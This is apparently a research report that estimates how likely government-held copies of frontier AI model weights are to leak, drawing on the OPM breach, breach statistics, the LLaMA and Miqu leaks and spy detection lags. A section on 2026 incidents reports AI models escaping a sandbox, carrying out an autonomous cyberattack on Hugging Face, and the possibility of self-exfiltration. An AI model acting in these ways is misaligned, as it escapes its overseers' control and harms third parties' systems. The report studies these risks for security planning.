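Most of the people known to have taken hacking tools from the CIA, the NSA and Trenchant worked there. Outsiders can also break into an agency's network from abroad. The best-documented example is the theft of security-clearance files from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages personnel matters for the federal government and ran background checks for most federal agencies. The files included what applicants had disclosed about their finances, drug use and mental health.

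### How long the intruders stayed

The first traces of the intruders date from July 2012, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). OPM learned of the intrusion on 20 March 2014, when the government's computer emergency team told it that data was leaving its network. OPM started logging traffic to and from the background-check system only that month, so nobody can establish everything the intruders took before then. A congressional staffer told Nextgov that the gap was about 17 months, though July 2012 to March 2014 is closer to 20.

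OPM watched this intruder for two months and removed it on 27 May 2014. But a second intruder had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials, and OPM missed it. The first sign of the second intruder came on 15 April 2015, according to the timeline in Krebs on Security (2016), 343 days after that login. By then, most of the damage was done:

| Date of theft | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
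| Before OPM kept logs | Manuals and descriptions of its computer systems, possibly more | Unknown |
| July–August 2014 | Background-check files | 21.5 million people |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | 4.2 million people |
| March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million people |

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that 3.6 million people were in both the background-check files and the personnel records, so the two thefts affected 22.1 million people in total. Early counts were unreliable. In July 2015, the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* put the stolen fingerprints at about 1.1 million, a fifth of the later figure. The same report quotes the director of national intelligence calling China the "leading suspect", which China disputed.

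OPM's network was unclassified, connected to the internet and open to contractors. Nextgov reports that 99 percent of users needed only a password to log in. The personnel records were in a data centre that OPM shared with the Interior Department. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by its Republican staff, called the breach preventable and blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring their own inspector general. The committee's senior Democrat objected that the report placed too little blame on contractors. That objection matters for model weights because some classified copies are on contractors' machines.

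### What changes on an isolated network

The OPM intruders used the internet to log in, control their software and send the files out. A model copy on an isolated network isn't exposed to that kind of theft unless somebody inside helps or carries something onto or off the network. At a House Oversight Committee hearing (2015), one speaker said that if information "isn't accessible on the network, it can't be hacked". That is roughly right about remote intruders but too strong as a general claim, since Trenchant's own manager took code from an air-gapped network.

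The intelligence agencies kept their own clearance database, Scattered Castles, and had refused to merge it with OPM's because they feared hacking. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials denied the breach had affected Scattered Castles, but would not say whether the two databases were linked. Scattered Castles apparently escaped the breach, but nobody has said whether the intruders tried to reach it, so this is only mild evidence that keeping databases separate protects them.

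To apply the record to the standard example, suppose that 25 large US agencies held files a foreign service wanted throughout 2010 to 2026. The 25 is a guess, and it gives 425 agency-years. If only the OPM theft counts, the chance of a loss over five years is 1.2 percent. A broader count adds the nine agencies that intruders entered through tampered SolarWinds software in 2020 and the two departments whose email the Storm-0558 hackers read in 2023. Counting all twelve break-ins raises the chance to 13 percent, but reading an agency's email is a much smaller breach than taking its most valuable files.

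Both figures are for connected networks. If one in ten of these intruders could also have taken a file from an isolated machine, the chances would fall to 0.12 and 1.4 percent, though one in ten is another guess. Insiders carried out the known thefts from the CIA's development network and Trenchant's air-gapped one, which is consistent with a low fraction, but a remote theft from an isolated network might be harder to discover.

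A break-in to an unclassified network can still endanger an isolated one indirectly. The Congressional Research Service quotes Senator Ben Sasse's suggestion that China might now have "the largest spy-recruiting database in history". A foreign service could search the stolen personnel records for administrators with debts or relatives abroad. So the OPM theft probably has more bearing on the chance that someone with access to the weights is compromised than on the chance of a remote intrusion.

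### From breach statistics to a forecast

One well-known break-in is a poor basis for estimating a rate, so researchers have tried using thousands of smaller ones. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California nonprofit, lists publicly reported data breaches at US organisations since 2005. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest fitted statistical distributions to the 2,234 breaches on the list that had a count of exposed records in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2015). They presented the work at a workshop in June 2015 and published a revised version in a journal the next year.

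They separated malicious breaches, such as hacking and insider theft, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. They first modelled the number of breaches per day with a Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a constant rate. It fitted very badly because the daily counts varied too much. A negative binomial distribution fitted well. It arises when the rate itself varies, for example because some organisations are much easier to break into than others.

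Breach sizes roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms formed a bell curve. This distribution has a heavy tail, so huge breaches are rare but much more common than they would be if the sizes themselves followed a bell curve. In the journal version, the median malicious breach exposed 3,141 records and the largest exposed 130 million.

Edwards and colleagues tested whether the typical size and frequency of breaches had changed over time, keeping a trend in their model only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. They found that neither had grown in ten years. The large annual increases in industry reports could easily be chance, because one very large breach can dominate a year's total. In their simulations with no underlying growth, the total number of exposed records still rose by 282 percent or more in about one in six year-to-year comparisons.

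The same simulations can also forecast the chance of a breach above a chosen size somewhere in the United States. The computer draws a random number of breaches for each future day and a random size for each breach, and the forecast is the share of runs with at least one breach above the chosen size. It can't give a rate per agency, because the list does not show how many organisations held data and lost none.

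### Why the forecast tripled

The workshop version of *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest) estimated a 7.8 percent chance of another breach of 80 million records, the size of the health insurer Anthem's, within three years. The 2016 journal version estimated 25.7 percent. Its data ran to September 2015 instead of February and had only 19 more breaches with record counts, 14 of them malicious. The additions included 21.5 million background checks at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and 37 million accounts at the dating site Ashley Madison. None was as large as Anthem's, which was already in the workshop data.

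In the workshop version, the median size of malicious breaches fell by 15.6 percent a year according to the text and by about 12 percent according to the fitted coefficient, which made huge breaches steadily less likely in the forecast period. With the new data, a constant median size fitted best. Edwards and colleagues also gave negligent breaches a new distribution, a skewed version of the log-normal that makes large values more likely.

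The published parameters are enough to estimate how much each change mattered. The expected number of huge breaches is the number of breaches in three years times the chance that any one of them is that large, and the usual exponential formula converts it into a probability. The results are close to the published forecasts:

| Model | Expected breaches of 80 million or more in three years | Chance of at least one |
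|---|---|---|
| Workshop version | 0.08 | 8% |
| The same, with the median malicious size held at its 2010 level | 0.16 | 15% |
| Also with the new distribution for negligent breaches | 0.20 | 18% |
| Also with the new fit for malicious breaches (journal version) | 0.28 | 25% |

Removing the decline roughly doubles the chance, and the other two changes account for the rest. Forecasts of smaller breaches changed much less. The chance of a breach of at least five million records within three years rose from 86 to 98 percent. That estimate was steadier because there were enough breaches of that size to support it, while the estimate for 80 million records depended on the shape of a curve where there were hardly any data.

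Counting past breaches gives another estimate. The workshop data contained three breaches of at least 80 million records in about ten years, which implies a 59 percent chance of another within three years. The log-normal curve predicts fewer of these breaches than had happened, and Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit exactly above one million records. In 2017, within the three-year window of both forecasts, hackers stole the records of 147.9 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. That outcome was about three times as likely under the journal forecast as under the workshop forecast, though a single event can't show which model was right.

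Leaks of frontier weights are at least as rare as breaches on this scale, and the records used to estimate their odds contain only a handful of events. Two such estimates may therefore differ threefold just because one uses a few more cases or a different curve.

### Whether old rates survive AI hacking

Edwards and colleagues suggest that breaches stayed constant because attackers and defenders were improving at about the same speed. If so, the historical rate is a guide to the future only while neither side improves faster than the other. AI models that find software flaws could end that balance, and in June 2026 a US senator described a test suggesting that they already had.

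At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that it had identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

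Finding a flaw is only one step towards breaking in, so the difference between the two accounts is large. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the agencies were probing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system. The milder account comes from a single anonymous source, and Warner's is second-hand. According to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Warner was using his account to argue for faster testing of models before release, which gave him a reason to put it strongly. But the official did not deny that Mythos eventually got in, and neither account rules out that Rudd said what Warner reported.

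Neither account makes clear where the testers started. If they ran Mythos from inside the classified networks, the result is weak evidence that an attacker could cross from the internet to an isolated machine, but much stronger evidence about what insiders could do. An analyst who could use such a model on the agency's network might gain an administrator's access to the weights file. In the agency with 5,000 cleared staff, the number of people able to reach the file could then rise from 200 to 5,000. At Herbig's overall rate of 0.61 cases per million person-years, that would raise the chance of a case over five years from 0.06 to 1.5 percent.

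Mythos is also unlikely to stay the only model with these abilities. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". They argued that defenders needed the best tools because adversaries were advancing rapidly. Their claim about the Mythos models also implies that an attacker would not need them.

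Defenders also benefit from this ability. The agencies in the Mythos test learned of flaws in their own systems and could start repairing them. Anthropic reported that after one month, the first partners in Project Glasswing had together found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Fixing these flaws stops attackers' models from using them, including in products that classified networks run.

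Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, though. Anthropic was withholding details until patches were widely deployed, and agencies can be slow to make repairs even after a major breach. GAO's *Information Security* (2017) reports that two years after the OPM breach became public, the agency had completed 11 of the 19 security improvements that the government's emergency team had recommended. Updates may take even longer to reach isolated networks, because someone has to bring each one in.

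The delay could matter more than which side eventually benefits. The twelve break-ins imply a rate of 0.028 per agency-year, or a 13 percent chance of a break-in over five years. AI might raise that rate fivefold until an agency repairs its systems, then cut it to half its historical level. Over the same five years, an agency that needs one year for the repairs would then face an 18 percent chance, and one that needs two years would face 28 percent. An agency that finished before the weights arrived would face 7 percent. These multipliers are invented, but with them even a one-year delay makes the historical rate too low for the period as a whole.

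## Leaks of model weights so far and forecasts of more

A few sets of model weights have leaked, and these leaks are more direct evidence than breaches of agency networks, clearance files and hacking tools. In the two best-known cases, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024, the developer gave the weights to selected outsiders and somebody then posted them online. A developer would also have to give its weights to an outsider to create a government-held copy, so these cases are an obvious starting point for estimating a leak rate.

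### LLaMA and Miqu

CyberScoop reported that when Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023, it offered the full weights only to researchers it approved case by case. The Verge (2023) reported that on 3 March, one week after Meta began taking requests, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread quickly, and someone asked Meta to add the link to its own page for the model's code. The number of people Meta had approved by then isn't public.

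Miqu, a Mistral model, took longer to leak. An anonymous user uploaded it on 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that it beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old model the company had built on Meta's Llama 2. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

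Mensch said that Mistral had made the model for "a few selected customers" and had finished the main phase of training on the day it released Mistral 7B. Mistral dates that release to 27 September 2023, so customers had Miqu for at most 123 days before it leaked.

The leaked version of Miqu was quantised, which means it stored each weight less precisely than the original, but it worked well enough that it makes sense to count it as a leak. Mistral had watermarked it. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but only if the developer sees the stolen files, so it would be little use against a foreign intelligence service that kept them private.

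Not every model shared this way leaks quickly. From May 2022, Meta gave researchers the weights of an earlier model, OPT-175B, on request. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), on whether they would become public through a leak or hack by 2023, resolved as "No".

| Model | Recipients | Number of recipients | Days from sharing to leak |
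|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Researchers, on request | Not public | No known leak in 241 days |
| LLaMA | Researchers approved case by case | Not public | 7 |
| Miqu | Early-access customers | "A few" | At most 123 |

The three models were shared for a total of 371 days, or about one year, and two of them leaked. At that rate, a leak over the standard example's five years would be almost certain. But LLaMA and Miqu are well known because they leaked, so this calculation has the same bias as Grimes's leak rates. If developers had also shared 50 other models with selected partners for a year each without a leak, the rate would be 2/51, or 0.039 per year, and the five-year chance would be 18 percent. The figure of 50 is invented, and nobody seems to have counted the actual number.

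### Researchers, customers and governments

Giving model weights to a vetted government differs from sharing them with researchers or customers mainly because the government keeps the file on a machine it guards. Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA to their own computers, and it had no control over who else used those computers. At Los Alamos, an OpenAI representative took the weights to one supercomputer under armed guard, and the scientists who use the model don't need the file.

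The penalties also differ. A researcher who passed on LLaMA was breaking Meta's terms and might have faced a lawsuit, while a cleared person who leaked a classified copy could spend decades in prison, as Joshua Schulte will. That should deter most people who would share a model out of enthusiasm, though the threat of prison didn't stop Manning or Teixeira.

The value of the weights, by contrast, raises the risk of theft. LLaMA was a research model, and Mensch called Miqu old, so a foreign service would have had little reason to run an operation against either, especially once anyone could download them. A current frontier model on a classified machine is a much better target. A government-held copy is therefore less likely than LLaMA to appear on a message board, but more likely to attract a thief who keeps the theft secret.

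Giving weights to a government does carry one of the risks that Mistral took. Mistral chose its customers but not their employees, one of whom leaked the model. A developer that gives weights to an agency similarly relies on the agency to choose its administrators, and perhaps on a contractor to choose some of them. Each further organisation that receives the file adds people the developer did not choose. If an agency passed copies to several universities for testing, the weights would face much of the risk that LLaMA's did, even if the agency's own machines were secure.

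The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are mainly evidence that written restrictions do little when the recipients control the machines. The rate of such leaks is a poor guide to the chance that a single guarded copy would leak.

### No confirmed theft from a frontier developer

Developers guard their own machines more like classified computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and no theft from a frontier developer had become public by early December 2026.

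Smaller companies have fared worse. Anlatan, which runs the story and image generator NovelAI, sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice about pages linking to its leaked software. The notice said Anlatan had twice caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". Including NovelAI would add an event to the record, but the exposure would then have to include the many other small companies that hold weights, most of which are poor comparisons for a government.

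Frontier developers' clean record is short. If five of them held frontier weights throughout 2023 to 2025, the record covers 15 developer-years. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/15, or 0.2 thefts per developer-year. If an agency-year carries the same risk as a developer-year, the standard example's chance of a leak could be as high as 63 percent. The Jeffreys formula gives 13 percent. Adding 2026 brings the record to nearly 20 developer-years and lowers the two figures to about 53 and 11 percent.

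Lowering the upper limit on the five-year chance of theft to 5 percent would take about 290 developer-years without a theft. Five developers would need 58 years to accumulate that many, and today's models would be worthless by then.

The record is also too short to show that weights are safer than hacking tools. Agencies lost tools twice in 20 to 50 agency-years, a rate of 0.04 to 0.1 per agency per year. If weights were stolen at the same rate, the chance of no theft in 15 developer-years would be between 22 and 55 percent.

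Counting people instead of organisations makes the record look more reassuring. Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at leading US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can interact with model weights in their daily work. If that were true of each of the five developers, they would have gone 15,000 person-years without a known theft. For the standard example's 1,000 person-years, the upper limit would then be 18 percent and the Jeffreys estimate 3.2 percent. But someone who can run experiments on a model can't necessarily copy its weights. If only 200 people at each developer could, the figures would return to 63 and 13 percent.

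The developers have had no confirmed thefts, but their security doesn't seem to be the reason. On RAND's five-level security scale, level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3.

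Meeting the standard for a security level still leaves considerable risk. Dean's version of the scale requires a 95 percent chance of defeating an attacker of the corresponding strength who tries to steal the weights in under two months. If five such attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent.

If security was weak and no thefts are known, perhaps few capable attackers made a serious attempt, or perhaps somebody succeeded and nobody noticed. Experts at a January 2026 workshop worried about the second possibility, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). They thought many developers still had security closer to that of a university or a startup, which left them open to "undetected compromise".

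Some evidence suggests that rivals have had an easier option than stealing weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

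Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, so it doesn't count as a leak, but it does make stealing the weights less necessary. If developers got better at blocking distillation, theft would become more attractive, and the low rate of known thefts up to 2026 would be a poor guide to later years. The agencies' silence about stolen weights is only weak evidence that none were stolen, because an intelligence agency that knew of a theft might prefer not to reveal it.

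### Incidents in 2026 that were not weight leaks

Several incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for leaks of weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, because of a packaging error. The code shows how the software around the model works but does not include the model's weights. The OECD's public database entry for this incident is misleadingly titled *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The "theft" refers to Anthropic's separate complaint about distillation.

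In April, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. They could use the model, but there is no sign that they obtained its weights, so the incident does not count as a weight leak. It could have been much worse if the contractor had stored the weights.

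On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI had also just described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had got out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

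In these reports, "escape" means that a model acted outside its test environment, not that its weights left OpenAI's machines, so neither incident is a known leak.

Even so, a model that can get out of a test environment might one day take its own weights, and the older records include no such case. Dean calls it self-exfiltration when an AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. An agency that let a model administer the computers it runs on would be giving file access to something not counted among the 200 people in the standard example. An isolated network would make it hard for the model to send its weights out, but the model could still put a copy on a less protected machine inside the agency. That would count as mishandling rather than a leak unless an unauthorised person obtained the copy.

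### What forecasters expect

Because the record is so short, an estimator might use published forecasts instead. The best known is in AI 2027, the scenario that Dean's security forecast accompanies. In early 2027 in that scenario, China steals the most advanced model built by OpenBrain, a fictional company representing the leading US developer. The US government finds out within a month, and OpenBrain then tightens its security.

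A scenario has to pick one course of events, so its date isn't an estimate of when a theft is most likely. Dean gives no probability that a theft will happen. The quick discovery in the scenario is optimistic, since the CIA took most of a year to learn of Schulte's theft and Trenchant took longer to learn of Williams's.

Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops on AI security and found a "strong consensus" that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. These professionals probably know more than most forecasters about how developers protect their weights. But they may worry more about theft than colleagues who don't attend such workshops, and few of them can know what foreign intelligence services have already tried.

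The other forecasts come from public websites:

| Source | What has to happen | Forecast | Would a leak from a government-held copy count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's poll | A state steals a frontier US model before 2030 | "Strong consensus" that one will | Probably, if a state took it |
| Metaculus | Someone steals or leaks the weights of any system from a frontier developer before 2030 | Only six forecasters by December 2024 | Yes |
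| Metaculus | Confirmation before 2027 that the AI models in the Hugging Face incident took OpenAI weights | 7% (14 forecasters, September 2026) | No |
| Manifold | Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack on it took weights | 41% (May 2026) | No |
| Manifold | Public attribution before 2030 of a theft from a frontier developer to a Russian actor | 50% (three traders) | No |

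The first Metaculus question is the closest to this report's question, but its forecast comes from only six people, which is too few to rely on much. The Metaculus question is also so broad that a leak of a small, outdated model would count as much as the theft of the best one.

The 7 percent from Metaculus is the chance that a theft will be confirmed, which is lower than the chance that the models took any weights. If investigators had only an even chance of confirming a real theft before 2027, the chance of a theft would be 14 percent. The Metaculus forecast also covers only one incident that has already happened, not how often such incidents will occur.

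The 41 percent comes from Manifold, where people bet play money, and it looks too high. The market had about seven months left, or 2.3 developer-years across the four companies, so its price implied 0.23 disclosed thefts per developer-year. That is slightly above the upper limit of 0.2 that the rule of three gives for 15 developer-years without a theft. The true rate would have to be higher still, because victims don't discover or announce every theft. None of the four companies had announced one by early December. Manifold's market on Russia is even less informative, because its three traders may have left the price near where it started.

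Low forecasts can be equally unreliable. In 2022, 57 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of OPT-175B leaking within about eight months at 1 percent. They were right that it probably wouldn't leak, but the same forecast for LLaMA would have been wrong within a week of its release.

None of these questions is specifically about government-held copies, and estimating the risk to such a copy from a general forecast depends heavily on what share of thefts would involve them. Suppose the consensus in Dean's poll amounts to a 90 percent chance that a state steals at least one frontier US model before 2030. If thefts are independent, that implies 2.3 expected thefts. If governments held three copies and a tenth of the thefts were of those copies, each copy would have a 7 percent chance of being stolen. If half the thefts were of those copies, the chance would be 32 percent.

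## Thefts that are found late or never

Joshua Schulte's theft is known only because WikiLeaks published the files. The CIA's Task Force admitted that the agency might never have noticed the theft if a foreign government had received the files and kept them secret.

A count of known thefts therefore misses far more quiet thefts than published ones. Suppose idealistic insiders publish ten secrets and recruited agents quietly steal another ten, but only four of the quiet thefts ever become known. The idealists would account for ten of the 14 known thefts, or 71 percent, although they committed only half of all the thefts. An agency that relied on this record would worry too much about idealists and too little about recruited agents.

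### Decades of undetected spying

Some American spies worked for foreign governments for a large part of their careers before anyone caught them:

| Spy | Employer | Began | Arrested | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | April 1985 | February 1994 | 9 years |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency | Late 1984 | September 2001 | 17 years |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | November 1979 | February 2001 | 21 years |
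| Manuel Rocha | State Department | 1973 | December 2023 | 50 years |

Hanssen worked in counterintelligence, so his job was to help catch spies. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes how the FBI and the CIA lost nearly every important human source against the Soviet Union in 1985 and 1986. An FBI task force investigated the losses and reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the bureau. But document controls were so poor that the task force could not establish who had known about the betrayed sources. In the 1990s the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer instead, and it did not investigate Hanssen until it received information identifying him in late 2000.

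Aldrich Ames paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, apparently without raising questions at the CIA, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994).

The start date for Montes comes from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). Herbig has her starting in 1980, which would add about four years. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that the head of the FBI's Cuba unit described the secret investigation of Montes to a longtime colleague, Hanssen. Hanssen was spying for Russia, not Cuba, but an undetected spy in his position could easily have helped another escape.

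Rocha admitted to having worked for Cuba since 1973, according to the Justice Department. He joined the State Department in 1981 and left in 2002, about two decades before the authorities caught him.

The appendix to Herbig's study gives approximate start and arrest dates for all 209 people it covers. The mean gap between the two dates is about 5.3 years and the median is about two, but 36 people, or 17 percent, went at least ten years without being caught. Fifty-four of the 209 never passed any information. If they were all caught almost immediately, the mean for the other 155 would be about seven years. These gaps slightly overstate the time to detection, because investigators often know about a spy for some months before arresting them.

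Most of these spies also stole repeatedly, which gave investigators more than one chance to catch them. A thief who has a complete set of weights can stop. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997) lists Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer, as spying from January 1963 to July 1964. He was arrested in July 1981, 17 years after he had stopped. Robert Lipka, who spied at the NSA, stopped in 1974 and remained free until 1996.

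### Why the known lags are too short

An average over known spies leaves out those who are still undetected, and they are likely to have the longest lags between starting to spy and being caught. Rocha had been a Cuban agent for about 42 years when Herbig's data ended in 2015, but he is not among the 209 people it covers.

This bias can be large. Suppose the true mean lag is ten years and thefts are spread evenly over a 20-year window. The thefts discovered by the end of the window would have a mean lag of only 4.8 years, because a theft from year 15, for example, would be counted only if it was discovered within five years.

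The same bias affects a trend that Herbig calls heartening. Of the people who began before 1980, 37 percent spied for five years or more. The figure fell to 26 percent for those who began in the 1980s and 18 percent for those who began later. But someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who started in the 1990s and was still undetected is missing from the data.

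Some of the improvement may be real. Taylor and Snow found that 23 percent of the spies caught between 1945 and 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38 percent of those caught from 1978 onwards, though neither figure includes spies who were never caught. They partly credit a 1978 law that set up a special court to authorise electronic surveillance, which made the resulting evidence easier to use in trials. The court issued 319 surveillance orders in 1980 and 575 in 1994.

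Those spies may also have been unusually careless. Taylor and Snow count at least 16 since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy to offer secrets. The FBI then met them in place of the Soviets. Taylor and Snow worry that a spy with real skill "might be very difficult to catch". A foreign intelligence service that wanted model weights would presumably use its more skilled people.

### Correcting the count

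The simplest correction assumes that a hidden theft has the same chance of coming to light in every year. The lags then follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and a theft that happened a years ago has been discovered with probability 1 − exp(−a/m). If thefts are spread evenly over a window of W years, averaging this probability over all values of a from 0 to W gives the discovered share at the end of the window:

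discovered share = 1 − (m/W)(1 − exp(−W/m))

If the mean lag before discovery is 10 years and the window is 20 years, the share of thefts discovered by the end of the window is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.135), or about 57 percent. The estimated total is the known count multiplied by 1/0.57, or about 1.8, so ten known thefts would imply nearly 18 in total.

Herbig's list helps check whether ten years is a sensible mean, because it shows who was still undetected at earlier dates. Of the 29 people on the list who began in the 1970s, the authorities had arrested 13, or 45 percent, by the end of 1979. By the end of 1989, they had arrested about 51 of the 74 who began in the 1980s, but 29 of the 74 passed no information. If the 51 included all 29, the authorities had arrested 22 of the 45 who did pass information, or 49 percent.

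For a ten-year window, shares of 45 and 49 percent correspond to mean lags of about 7.5 and 6.5 years. The true means must be somewhat higher, since further discoveries like Rocha's reduce the shares. A mean lag of ten years is therefore a reasonable, perhaps slightly pessimistic, assumption for a spy who succeeds in passing something on.

The exponential distribution fits only roughly. With a mean of 5.3 years, it predicts that about 2 percent of people would go undetected for more than 20 years, but 18 of Herbig's 209 people, or 9 percent, did. The list seems to mix people the authorities caught quickly with a smaller group who were very hard to catch.

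Some thefts may never come to light. If u is the share that would stay hidden forever, the discovered share is (1 − u) times the result of the formula. For a 20-year window, the known count has to be multiplied by the following amounts:

| Share never discovered | Mean lag of 5 years | Mean lag of 10 years | Mean lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
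| 50% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 75% | 5.3 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

The share of spies who are never discovered, u, can't be estimated from a list of discovered spies, because undiscovered spies have no lags to measure. Yet as u grows, it soon affects the multiplier more than the mean lag does. Doubling the mean lag from 5 to 10 years raises the multiplier by a third, while raising u from zero to 50 percent doubles it.

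The invented record of two leaks in 100 agency-years gave the standard example a 9.5 percent chance of a leak. Multiplying the number of leaks by 1.8 raises that chance to 16 percent, and multiplying by 3.5 raises it to 30 percent.

The multiplier applies only to quiet thefts, because published leaks need little or no correction. If a record contains two published leaks and two quiet thefts, and the multiplier is 3.5, the corrected total is 2 + 2 × 3.5 = 9, compared with 14 if all four were multiplied.

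Scaling up the number of known thefts has no effect when that number is zero, so the exposure should be multiplied by the discovered share instead. Five frontier developers had no confirmed thefts of weights in the 15 developer-years from 2023 to 2025. If the mean lag is ten years, the discovered share over a three-year window is only 14 percent, so the record counts as about two developer-years of exposure. The rule-of-three limit then rises from 0.2 to 1.5 thefts per developer-year, which rules out very little, and the Jeffreys estimate for the standard example rises from 13 to 46 percent. With a mean lag of one year, the discovered share would be 68 percent and the Jeffreys estimate 18 percent. The reassurance this record offers therefore depends mostly on how quickly the developers would notice a theft.

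### Archives, defectors and tools in foreign hands

The receiving service's records are one of the few sources of evidence about spies who made no mistakes. According to Benson's *The Venona Story*, the US Army's codebreakers began a programme, later called Venona, on 1 February 1943 to read encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages. The first arrest based on a Venona lead came in March 1949. ClearanceJobs' *The Power of Counterintelligence* (2022) names the spy as Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom the Soviets had recruited in 1944. The decrypts eventually identified 349 people in the United States with covert ties to Soviet intelligence, although the codebreakers could read only a fraction of the messages.

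Defectors can provide similar evidence. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, brought his notes on the service's files to Britain in 1992, and they helped to expose Lipka. But this kind of evidence arrives unpredictably, and often too late to help the victim. Some of the spies in the Manhattan Project became publicly known only after 2000. If evidence about stolen weights took that long to emerge, the model would have been obsolete for decades.

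Stolen hacking tools sometimes turn up in foreign hands sooner. Researchers publicly traced the Chinese copy of EpMe to the NSA more than six years after the copy's 2014 timestamp. They could do so only because the Shadow Brokers had published the original. A tool that the thieves never used, or whose original never became public, might never have been recognised.

### Estimating the hidden total from two lists

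Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population when they can't see them all. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the whole population.

The same reasoning could apply to spies. Suppose investigators have caught 40 spies from a certain period, a foreign archive names 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The investigators caught 12 of the archive's 30, or 40 percent. If they also caught 40 percent of all spies, there were 40/0.4 = 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different people, so 42 would still be unknown. In general, the estimated total is the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the number of people on both.

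This method works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other, which is rarely true of spies. Suppose there are 100 spies, half of them careless and half careful, and each list includes 60 percent of the careless spies but only 10 percent of the careful ones. Each list would have 35 names. On average, 18.5 names would be on both, nearly all of them careless spies, and the estimate would be 35 × 35/18.5, or 66. It would miss about a third of the spies.

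Real lists of spies often share their sources too. Taylor and Snow's database of 139 people and Herbig's of 209 both rely on public information about people the authorities had identified, so a spy whom nobody ever identified could not appear in either. Taylor and Snow also write that their research would have been impossible without earlier work by the centre that later published Herbig's study. The two lists overlap heavily, and a calculation that treated them as independent could underestimate how many spies are missing from both.

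Soviet records have a similar problem. The Wilson Center's *Index and Concordance to Alexander Vassiliev’s Notebooks and Soviet Cables* (2014) covers nine notebooks of material from KGB archives and the messages that Venona deciphered. The two lists are not independent, because a source important enough to appear in the KGB's files was also more likely to appear in its cables. Their overlap would therefore be too large and the estimated total too low.

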